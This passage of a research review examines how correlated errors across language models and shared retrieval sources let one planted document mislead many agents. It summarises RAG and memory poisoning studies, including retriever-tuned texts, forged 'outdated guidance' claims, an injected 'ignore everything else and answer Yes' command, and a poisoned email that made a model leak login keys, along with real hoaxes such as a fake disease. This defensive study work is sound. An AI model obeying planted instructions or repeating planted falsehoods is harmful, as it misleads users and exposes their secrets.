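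In the 2014 incident, the computers applied their rules correctly to the readings they received. A computer of another make with the same rules would have pushed the nose down too. The crew got better evidence by confirming their airspeed against the handbook's values for pitch and engine power, which is signal diversity in Preckshot's sense. About a month later the manufacturer told airlines that if two or three sensors froze at the same angle, they should switch off two of the three units, so that the computers would stop relying on them for stall protection.

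### Language models that err alike

Knight and Leveson's question also applies to language models, which share much of their training text rather than a specification. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One dataset held the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Another held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

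On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face data, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The 60% figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is based on 71 models.

Having the same developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and about 2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, added about 8. These effects are modest beside the overall level of agreement, so switching developers does little by itself to reduce it. The more worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. An operator who picks the five best models on the market may therefore get five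 that tend to make the same mistakes.

Some of this agreement may be on correct answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be counted as sharing a mistake. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since weak models also agreed with one another more than chance would predict.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the grader's own company.

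In the benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right only 80% of the time, would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

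### The effective number of voters

Survey statisticians have a simple way to express how much a correlated group is worth, which researchers now apply to agents. By the variance formula in the previous section, correlation multiplies the variance of a group's average by 1 + (n − 1)c. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of voters, the size of an independent group whose average would vary just as much:

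n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With c = 0, n agents are worth n. With c = 1, they are worth one. For anything in between, the number approaches 1/c as the group grows, so the correlation sets a ceiling that no amount of extra agents can lift. These values come straight from the formula:

| Correlation c | 5 agents | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
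| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports c, the correlation between agents' errors, for a simulated prediction market, where agents bet on answers and the price serves as the group's forecast. Ten agents running the same small Llama model bet on questions with two possible answers. Their c was 0.70, which makes the ten worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents all did about equally well. The paper's claim that 1,000 such agents are worth about 1.4 forecasters is extrapolated from the formula, since the largest market tested had 40.

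Mixing models helped. The researchers ran agents on four models of similar size (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) and found an average correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, which is an improvement but still far from ten. Giving ten agents on one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, so in this test different prompts did nearly as well as different models.

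Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training step that pushes a model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step. In one family, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. They acknowledge that using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, may have inflated all these numbers. The models were also small by 2026 standards, though Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect larger models to differ more from one another.

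The effective number can hide the damage from a poisoned source, because it assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated and averages over all questions. In the previous section's worked example, a very large group with a correlation of 0.20 is worth about five independent voters, yet it almost always gets the poisoned questions wrong. An operator who monitored only the effective number would have no warning of these failures.

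### What a second model buys

If an attacker poisons one company's training data so that its model gives the pump's limit as 120 °C, the four agents on other models can answer 80 °C and outvote it. Model diversity also helps against a model that misreads tables or was damaged by a faulty update, because a different model may not have the same fault. The studies above suggest that this protection is much weaker than the example implies, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and the best models share the most.

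Nobody gave the models a false document to read in the leaderboard questions or the prediction market, so the main common causes of the correlations of 0.40 and above are the models themselves and the difficulty of the questions. A shared source adds another common cause, and Dietrich and List's theorem applies to it however different the readers are.

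## How one document reaches many agents

The false service bulletin about the pump can mislead all five agents only if it gets into all five prompts. The attacker writes it once, in a place the agents search, and ordinary retrieval can then copy it into each agent's prompt. The number of agents it reaches depends mostly on the kind of source and less on how each agent searches it.

### From writing to reading

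Before any agent asks a question, the attacker publishes a web page, edits a wiki, uploads a file or gets an agent to store a note. Then, still before any question, a crawler or an import job copies the text, usually cuts it into passages, and computes the embeddings or word lists that let a search find each passage.

An attacker writes a document once and it is indexed once, but agents can retrieve it any number of times. Misleading five thousand agents therefore takes no more writing than misleading five.

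A model reads a planted text only if it is among the k highest-scoring texts that the retriever returns for the target question. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. The text must also persuade the model, and whether it does depends on the model. A text can be retrieved without persuading the model. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that matched the question perfectly but made no false claim, the retriever returned all of them, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into Google.

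Their full attack easily met the retrieval condition, even when the attacker could neither see the knowledge base nor query the retriever. They planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved five, and on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The poison fraction f, the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned, was therefore close to 1. The success rates of 90% and above thus come from models that had almost nothing else to read.

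Agents that share a source may retrieve different passages because they word their searches differently. This gives some protection against documents written to match one particular wording. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that attacks worked less well on chat systems that rewrite each question in light of the conversation so far. But a single poisoned document can still reach every agent. If each of the five agents retrieves five documents and the poisoned bulletin is the only one they share, every agent has read the bulletin, even though the overlap ratio o, the share of retrieved documents that the agents have in common, is only one fifth.

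### Who can write to a source, and who reads it

| Shared source | Who can write to it | Which agents one write can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Open web, through a search index or search service | Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or post in a forum | Agents at any company whose search service indexes the page |
| Company knowledge base | Employees, contractors, and outsiders whose files, messages or web pages the firm imports | Every agent that searches that knowledge base |
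| Tool or API output | The tool's operator, whoever supplies its data, and anyone who breaks into it | Every agent that asks the tool for the altered item |
| Shared agent memory | The agents themselves, and through them anyone whose text an agent reads | Every agent that uses the memory, in later sessions too |

The open web has the most writers and readers. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could make malicious edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than the few short texts their attack needs. Most outsiders can't access a company knowledge base, but the maintenance firm copies web pages into its own, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add text to it indirectly.

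Ranking gives search results modest protection that tool outputs lack. A search returns the best few of many candidates, but an agent that asks a parts database for the pump's temperature limit gets one record. If someone has altered that record, every agent that asks for it receives the false value, with no other passage to compare it with.

Shared memory is unusual because agents write to it during normal work. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such memories, describes a common design in which nearly every interaction adds an entry, and the agent retrieves the k entries closest to each new question. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, traces how an attacker's text can enter memory without the attacker writing to it directly. When a task ends, the memory system extracts notes from everything that happened, including any document or message the agent read, and it retrieves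 relevant notes before later tasks.

The false limit of 120 °C could therefore reach agents that never searched the web, and it would arrive with no record of where it came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which presents a memory system with its own defences, describes agents that process malicious web content or tool output and store the result as trusted memory. *SMSR* points out that when one store serves many users, one user's interactions can affect the answers that everyone else gets later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. This is a problem for designers, because people add memory to agents so that the agents will use it.

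### Do commercial AI search systems read the same pages?

An operator who combines answers from several AI search products may hope that each reads a different part of the web. Researchers who compare the pages these products cite mostly find little overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. Two lists of ten with two items in common score 2/18, or 11%.

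In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 6 June 2026. For the same question, two engines' lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.8% for exact web addresses and 2.7% for domains. In 85% of the comparisons, the two lists shared no addresses. The sample is narrow because all the questions were about software for tracking visibility in AI search, a market where Tannenbaum's company sells services. Comparing exact addresses also counts a page with two addresses as two pages, though comparing domains avoids this problem.

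A larger study, *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared the domains that each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten results for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro.

Gemini's figure is striking because the researchers ran it with Google Search as its source. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google's ordinary results and the generated summaries shown with them, called AI Overviews, share only 18% of their sources on average. So two systems can use one company's search technology and still cite mostly different pages. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) looked further down the list, at Google's top 100 links, and found that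 Gemini overlapped with them the most and the GPT models the least. This suggests that some systems choose different pages from a common pool, and a poisoned page in that pool is available to all of them.

Low overlap between engines' citation lists shouldn't be counted as input diversity, partly because each engine's list changes a great deal from one run to the next. Tannenbaum compared each engine's lists for the same question on consecutive days and found an average Jaccard index of only 33% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. He had no earlier lists from Google. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated questions, found that pairs of ChatGPT answers from the same search query cited different domains in 64% of cases. Random variation doesn't explain the whole gap between engines, because in Tannenbaum's data one engine's lists on consecutive days were about 42 times more alike than two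 engines' lists on the same day. But it does mean that an engine that misses the planted page one day may find it the next.

Different citations also don't guarantee different answers. *Ask Again* scored the similarity of ChatGPT's ranked lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of answers from the same search query scored 0.82 when they cited the same domains and only slightly less, 0.77, when they cited different ones. The sites may have agreed with one another, or the model may have relied mostly on its training. Tannenbaum adds that a citation list need not include every page that influenced an answer, so the engines may read more of the same material than their citations show.

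Some sites also recur across engines, even if they rarely appear for the same question. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how unevenly ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini spread their citations over domains. Together they scored 0.68 on the Gini index, where 0 means that every domain receives equally many citations and a value near 1 means that a few receive nearly all. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) compared Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity over whole sets of product questions. In one product category, roughly two fifths of the domains that ChatGPT and Perplexity used also appeared in another engine's answers. An attacker who can post on one of these popular sites is more likely to reach several engines than one who sets up a new page.

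The type of question matters most for the pump. Thousands of pages rank smartphones, so engines can easily cite different ones. Chen and colleagues tested 216 questions that each compared two brands, half about well-known brands and half about more specialized ones. For most of the systems, the overlap with Google's sources was 3 to 4 percentage points higher on the specialized brands, and the AI systems' sources also overlapped slightly more with one another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of review sites and discussion threads that cover specialized products. The increase is small, but it suggests slightly less variety in sources for an operator with technical questions. For the temperature limit of one industrial pump, the web may hold little more than a manual and a few copies of it, so engines that search well will find the same pages.

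### Different search methods over one collection

Agents can also differ in the retriever that passes documents from the shared source to the model. Five agents might search one knowledge base with five different embedding models, or some might match keywords while others compare embeddings. Whether these differences protect them depends on how the planted document gets into the search results.

Some attacks exploit the peculiarities of one retriever. An attacker with access to its parameters can adjust a text by program until its embedding is close to those of many questions, even if the text becomes gibberish. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, built such documents for eight retrievers, six of which run on large language models. They planted up to 50 documents in collections of millions, then counted how often at least one reached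 the top 20 results for questions not used in the tuning. With 50 documents, the rate against the retriever they had tuned them for ranged from 0% for GTE to 99.5% for Contriever on one of the datasets. The rate stayed below 1% whenever they used documents tuned for one retriever against any of the other seven.

Retriever diversity works well against attacks like these, because a document tuned to one agent's retriever would almost never reach the others. However, this result covers only direct transfer. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first build an imitation of the target retriever and tune documents against it, and they warn that such attacks could come closer to matching attacks with full access.

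A single retriever can also combine two search methods. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined embeddings with BM25, a standard keyword formula that rewards a document for containing the question's words, especially the rare ones. The combined score is

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b,

where v is the vector score, b is the keyword score, and α sets the mix. The system rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each question. Thornton's attacks used pairs of documents, one that looked harmless and one that carried the harmful content, both tuned for vector search. He measured co-retrieval, which means that both documents appeared in the top five. In a collection of 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site on computer security, this happened in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) with vector search alone. With the combined score it happened in none of the 50, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or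 0.7. The tuning had moved the documents' embeddings towards the question without giving them enough of its words, so the keyword score pushed them down the list.

*RAGuard* (2026), a paper on a layered defence, also found that keyword search was harder to mislead. The attack used a language model to change the meaning of texts while keeping most of their keywords. It succeeded on about 3% to 10% of questions with ordinary vector search and 0% to 1% with keyword search. Some tests included as few as 33 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

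None of this stops a page that is relevant but false. Good retrievers rank relevant texts highly, so two of them will both tend to favor a page that names the pump and gives its temperature limit, however differently they work inside. The false bulletin is such a page, and it doesn't depend on a quirk of any retriever.

Zou and colleagues' experiments support this. As a baseline, they planted false passages with nothing added to help the retriever find them. On Natural Questions, these made up about half of the retrieved texts, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one passage, they made up nearly all of the retrieved texts, and the attack succeeded on 100% of questions. The full attack, run without knowledge of the retriever, worked about equally well on three retrievers, with success rates of 95% to 97% on Natural Questions.

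Combining search methods doesn't reliably keep planted texts out either. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), planted texts that shared the question's wording reached the results for every targeted question on two datasets when the search used a small embedding model. When the planted texts shared only two randomly chosen words with a long question, they still reached the combined keyword and vector results 39.5% of the time. These figures measure only retrieval, so the answers could still have been right.

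Thornton's later tests also weaken his main result. When he tuned the two planted documents for both keyword and vector search, they appeared together in all 25 trials. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, documents tuned only for vector search appeared together in all 25 trials under every mix of the two search methods. Both tests used samples of 2,000 documents, which made the top five easier to reach than in the full collection. He counted most of these attacks as failures because the planted documents also came up for harmless questions, where someone might notice them. That matters less to an attacker who plants a false fact, since the attack is hardly weakened if the bulletin also turns up for other questions about the same pump.

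### Crowded collections

A collection's size alone offers little protection against planted documents. Zou and colleagues' attack worked on collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, because a planted document competes only with texts that closely match the question. Having many correct texts among those close matches helps.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with five standard question sets. They made medium and large expansions of each by adding more texts that contain the correct answers, then ran the same attacks on all versions. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions for two of the attacks.

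| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The 62% is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same attack. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the two studies used different language models.

For most questions in the original collection, only one of the top five retrieved texts was correct, which left room for planted ones. In the expanded versions, several correct texts scored highly, so fewer planted texts were retrieved, and those that were appeared alongside more correct ones. CorruptRAG-AK held up better because it is designed to make each planted text as persuasive as possible. It still succeeded 44% of the time on the large expansion of MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

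Retrieving more texts per question helps only if the collection contains correct ones. On the original Natural Questions collection, most attacks stayed highly effective even when the system retrieved up to 30 texts, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded collections, retrieving more texts brought in more planted ones but also more correct ones, and attacks generally did no better. The exceptions were CorruptRAG-AK and a related attack, which became more effective on the medium expansion as the system retrieved more texts.

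Crowding therefore protects common questions better than obscure ones. Many web pages say who runs OpenAI, and a live search would return many of them alongside the forgery. Zou and colleagues' fixed collection of Wikipedia passages had far fewer. The pump's limit may appear in only one manual. The maintenance firm could add more documents that give the figure of 80 °C, and adding documents in this way reduced the attacker's success in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the attacker can add copies too, and in a knowledge base that imports web pages, each extra copy takes little more than publishing another page.

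## How models from different companies respond to the same poisoned document

Suppose each of the maintenance firm's agents finds both the false service bulletin and the genuine manual in its top five results. The agents run on models from five companies. Whether they all answer 120 °C depends on how each model treats a relevant, well-written document that is wrong.

### Why a false document needs no flaw in the model

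A false document doesn't need a mistake in the model to work, because a RAG system instructs its model to answer from the retrieved text. A model that does this well will answer 80 °C from the genuine manual and 120 °C from the forged bulletin. Any company that sells models for this work wants them to rely on the documents they receive, so separately trained models end up behaving the same way. Most software attacks, by contrast, exploit a mistake in one product that a rival product may not contain.

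The PoisonedRAG experiments depended on this habit. Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could neither inspect nor query the model under attack. They asked GPT-4 to write a short passage supporting the false answer, gave the passage back to GPT-4 with the question, and requested a new passage if GPT-4 did not give the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. The passages also misled models from Google and Meta. When weaker models wrote the passages, the attack still succeeded on 79% to 99% of questions.

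Attacks that tune a string until one model gives the wanted answer are more fragile. Like the documents tuned to a single retriever, the string may not work on another model. Zou and colleagues said they wrote plain passages partly because it is hard to make tuned strings work across models. They also tested a tuned string as a baseline, and it succeeded on at most 2% of questions. But the retriever never returned that string, so the result isn't evidence of how models respond to such strings.

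Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how well tokens tuned on one embedding model work on others. They put about ten tuned tokens in front of a planted text to push it into the top five results for questions from a financial dataset. Tokens tuned on the smallest Qwen3 embedding model worked well on other Qwen models but succeeded for only 10% of questions when OpenAI's model did the search. Tokens tuned on OpenAI's model succeeded for 74% of questions on average across the models tested. By contrast, Li and colleagues' gibberish documents almost never worked on a second retriever.

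Model diversity can weaken an attack that depends on one model's parameters, but it does much less against a passage that works because of its meaning.

### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues tested their attack on eight models from around 2023: Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three sizes of Vicuna, which university researchers built from Llama. The attacker planted five texts per question among millions of genuine ones and knew nothing about the retriever. The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across all the models and three datasets. GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 model both gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from the Natural Questions dataset, although GPT-4 was much more capable.

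These models read almost nothing but planted texts. Success rose with the number of planted texts among the five retrieved, and it was very high only when at least four were planted. When Chang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the smaller Llama 2 model with a single planted text, it succeeded on 58% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. An agent that searched in several steps and chose its own queries was also somewhat harder to mislead. Even with five planted texts per question, it gave the attacker's answer on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three datasets.

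Later attacks needed fewer planted texts. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. They checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so five planted texts would outnumber the genuine ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text that describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text into more natural prose so that it also affects related questions.

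Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG beat four earlier attacks on three datasets. Its second version, CorruptRAG-AK, held up better than PoisonedRAG in the previous section as the collection gained correct texts.

The attack relies on models' tendency to trust recent information, which is hard to call a defect. A technician who finds a manual that gives a limit of 80 °C and a later bulletin in which the manufacturer raises it to 120 °C will normally follow the bulletin. The false bulletin about the pump takes the same form. It makes the manual look outdated, so the manual no longer counts as evidence against it. Extra copies of the manual may help a model that counts the documents on each side, but they give a model that reasons about dates no reason to reject the bulletin.

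### Models that decline to answer

More recent comparisons show much larger differences between models. In *Needle-in-RAG*, a paper on tracing a wrong answer back to the planted words that caused it, Cui and Liu (2026) ran five poisoning attacks against six models. They sorted the replies into planted false answers, abstentions, and all other answers, which could include correct ones. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over the five attacks.

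| Model | Company | Gave the planted answer, Natural Questions | Abstained, Natural Questions | Gave the planted answer, MS MARCO | Abstained, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Google | 86–95% | 0–2% | 51–69% | 1–3% |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 82–93% | 0–2% | 52–58% | 1–5% |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 72–92% | 0–12% | 50–65% | 2–10% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 40–86% | 8–55% | 42–57% | 8–23% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 48–57% | 34–49% | 32–40% | 21–38% |
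| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 3–6% | 93–97% | 3–10% | 88–95% |

Cui and Liu conclude that the outcome depended more on the model and the dataset than on the attack. But the company that made a model is a poor guide to how it will respond. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini come from the same company and behaved very differently, while Gemma and Llama 3 come from different companies and behaved much alike. An operator who replaced Gemma with Llama 3 for the sake of diversity would have gained little, but replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini would have removed most of the planted answers.

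GPT-5 mini's caution is useful only if the model answers normally when the documents are sound. A model that abstained on nine questions in ten regardless of what it read would be safe but useless. Rates measured under attack don't show whether GPT-5 mini is such a model.

An abstention also affects a vote differently from a correct answer. If three of the firm's agents answer 120 °C and two abstain, 120 °C still has a majority of all five. The abstentions protect the group only under a stricter rule, such as one that sends the question to a person whenever any agent abstains. Under that rule, a single cautious model could protect four credulous ones, but it would cause many interruptions if it often abstained on sound evidence.

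### When the document contradicts what the model knows

A model that already knows the right answer from its training could have a reason to distrust the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tests how much this knowledge helps, using documents that are genuine but out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without any documents. They then added one outdated document and counted how many of those answers became wrong.

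GPT-5.5 initially answered most of the medical questions correctly, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers. With a neutral prompt that did not tell the models to trust the document, the outdated text overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. Explicitly telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Results did not differ systematically between small and large models.

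These rates count every wrong answer, whether or not it came from the document, so they are not quite attack success rates. The automatic judge that classified the replies was also imperfect, agreeing with the final human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200. The two people who labelled that sample had at first agreed on only 76% of it.

The maintenance firm's engineers will probably give all five agents the same instructions, such as "answer only from the retrieved documents". If that sentence doubles each model's susceptibility, as it roughly did for Llama and Qwen, it is another cause of error common to all five agents, and replacing the models does not remove it. Softer wording would make the whole group less susceptible, but it might also make the agents slower to accept a genuine change. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials,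 and this deference makes retrieval useful when the manufacturer really has revised a limit.

Resistance also varied with the subject. When the models were told to follow the document, the outdated text overturned 91% of correct medical answers from the larger Llama model and 85% from the larger Qwen model. On software questions, the rates for the four models tested ranged from 17% to 35%.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. For 50 of the changes, they showed the models the same old document but dated the question either before or after the guidance changed. The date alone had little effect on the answers. If the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

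This is reassuring for a firm that keeps accurate records of which documents are still valid. It is less so where an attacker can write to the source, because CorruptRAG also forges statements that older guidance no longer applies. The experiment used only true statements of this kind, but a model that follows them so reliably would probably also follow a convincing false one, unless the system takes validity dates from somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

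The pump bulletin may not conflict with anything the models learned in training. Their training data contains a great deal about heart attacks and court rulings, but probably little or nothing about the temperature limit of one industrial pump. If none of the five models learned the 80 °C limit, only the other retrieved documents can contradict the bulletin.

### False facts and hidden commands

A poisoned document may contain a command instead of a false claim, and a model that resists one may not resist the other. Zou and colleagues found little difference between the two attacks' success rates on PaLM 2. On HotpotQA, false passages succeeded on every question and injected commands on 93%, and almost every retrieved text was planted in both cases.

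Chang and colleagues tested commands more widely, on 11 models and 11 datasets. They planted a single text containing a command to ignore everything else and answer "Yes" to any question. They counted only questions that the system did not already answer "Yes" from the clean documents, and the success rate was often close to 100%. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than the untuned versions. They conclude that "retrieval is the universal failure point", meaning that nearly any model will obey a malicious text once that text reaches the top results.

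"Universal" is too strong for this evidence. The models named in the test are Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna, all open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. In Cui and Liu's experiments, GPT-5 mini mostly did not go along with planted text, although those attacks relied mainly on false content. But proprietary models can also follow planted commands. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, Chang and colleagues found that one poisoned email made GPT-4o leak secret login keys in more than 80% of trials.

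Thornton compared five models from three companies in his study of combined keyword and vector search. He wrote 15 scenarios, each with planted documents containing harmful security instructions, such as advice to switch off login checks. He gave each model these documents together with harmless ones, and counted the attack as successful if a program found usable attack instructions in the reply. GPT-4o mini separately judged whether each reply was a safety violation.

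| Model | Attack succeeded | Judged a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% (7) | 33.3% (5) |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% (8) | 86.7% (13) |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.3% (8) | 86.7% (13) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% (9) | 6.7% (1) |
| Llama 4 | 93.3% (14) | 93.3% (14) |

The first four models differ in the first column by one or two scenarios out of 15, which is well within chance. A standard 95% interval for GPT-5.3 runs from about 25% to 70%. GPT-5.3 also ran at a higher randomness setting than the others because its interface required it. The gap between Llama 4 and the rest is more convincing.

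The two columns rank the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.3 on the first measure and far better on the second. Thornton explains that Claude could acknowledge the planted material without giving usable instructions. If so, the program that detected successful attacks probably counted some replies as successes when they only described the planted text.

He attributes the differences largely to safety training, which teaches models to withhold dangerous help. A model that refuses to explain how to disable a login check has no similar reason to reject the pump's false limit, because the sentence "the maximum operating temperature is 120 °C" does not look harmful. A firm that chose its models by their scores against injected commands or harmful instructions could still end up with five models that all accept the bulletin's claim.

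### What the differences are worth in a vote

Some models resist much better than others, so a mixed group may include members that reject the false answer. But a vote helps only if most members resist on the same question, and each model's average resistance doesn't show whether they do.

Thornton's totals illustrate this well because every model faced the same 15 scenarios. Take a panel of GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4, for which the attack succeeded in 7, 9 and 14 scenarios. Suppose the attacker beats the panel whenever at least two of the three fail. The following figures are original calculations from his totals, and they show the full range of possible results:

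- If GPT-5.3 and Claude fail in the same scenarios as far as possible, the attacker beats the panel in 8 of the 15.
- If they fail in different scenarios as far as possible, the attacker beats the panel in all 15.

Even the better result is worse than asking GPT-5.3 alone. Diversity is usually meant to spread out errors, but this panel does worse when its two stronger members fail in different places. Llama 4 fails almost everywhere, so it almost always supplies the second wrong vote when either of the others fails.

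Replacing Llama 4 with GPT-4o, for which the attack succeeded in 8 scenarios, changes the range to 5 to 12 scenarios. This panel could do better than GPT-5.3 alone or much worse, with the same averages in both cases. It does best when all three models fail together in five scenarios and otherwise fail separately, since the other two models outvote a lone failure. It does worst when exactly two models share every failure.

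In Ahmed and colleagues' results, Llama and Qwen, which come from different companies, were both easy to mislead about medicine and much harder to mislead about software. This suggests that some questions make many models easy to mislead at once. The larger models' susceptibility was far above one half in medicine and below it in software, so a vote among similar models would tend to make the medical answers worse and the software answers better.

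## Real cases in which one false source misled several systems

Evidence from public chatbots is messier than evidence from laboratory tests, but it comes from products people use and from pages almost anyone could have published. In laboratory tests, researchers choose the documents each model reads. Public chatbots search the live web, and outsiders see only the pages a chatbot cites.

### A page about eating hot dogs

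Early in 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked Germain first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the claim as fact within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), a summary of his BBC article, lists three systems from two companies that repeated the claim: Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It lists Claude as the only one that didn't.

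Germain had also published a page about made-up traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping. When the interviewer typed the topic into Google during their conversation, the AI Overview described two of them, including a Portland sergeant who supposedly directed traffic with hoops.

Companies don't retrain their models within a day of a blog post, so the hot-dog claim almost certainly reached the systems through search, where it had very little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on search interest in the topic shows a flat line.

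Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article that put her first in a later contest, but one of the AI systems (Germain couldn't remember which) still named him as the champion. He thinks more sources were repeating his claim by then, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, AI systems can keep repeating an early false claim after a competing one appears, and a published correction may even reinforce it.

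### An invented disease

The medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues at Sweden's University of Gothenburg tested chatbots by inventing an eye disease, bixonimania, and putting fake papers about it online. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among the chatbots that repeated the false information, although an AI system wrote the entry's summary. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, a secondhand account, adds Perplexity. It reports that Copilot called bixonimania a "rare condition" on 13 April 2024, within weeks of the fake papers. If those dates are right, Copilot probably got this claim through search as well.

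Systems from at least three companies accepted the hoax papers, even though the papers included thanks to "Starfleet Academy" and an explicit statement that the research was made up. By Dietrich and List's definition, this evidence was not misleading, because an ideal reader would have rejected it.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might suggest bixonimania even to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids without mentioning it. Many genuine pages cover those symptoms, so a lack of competing sources can't fully explain this failure.

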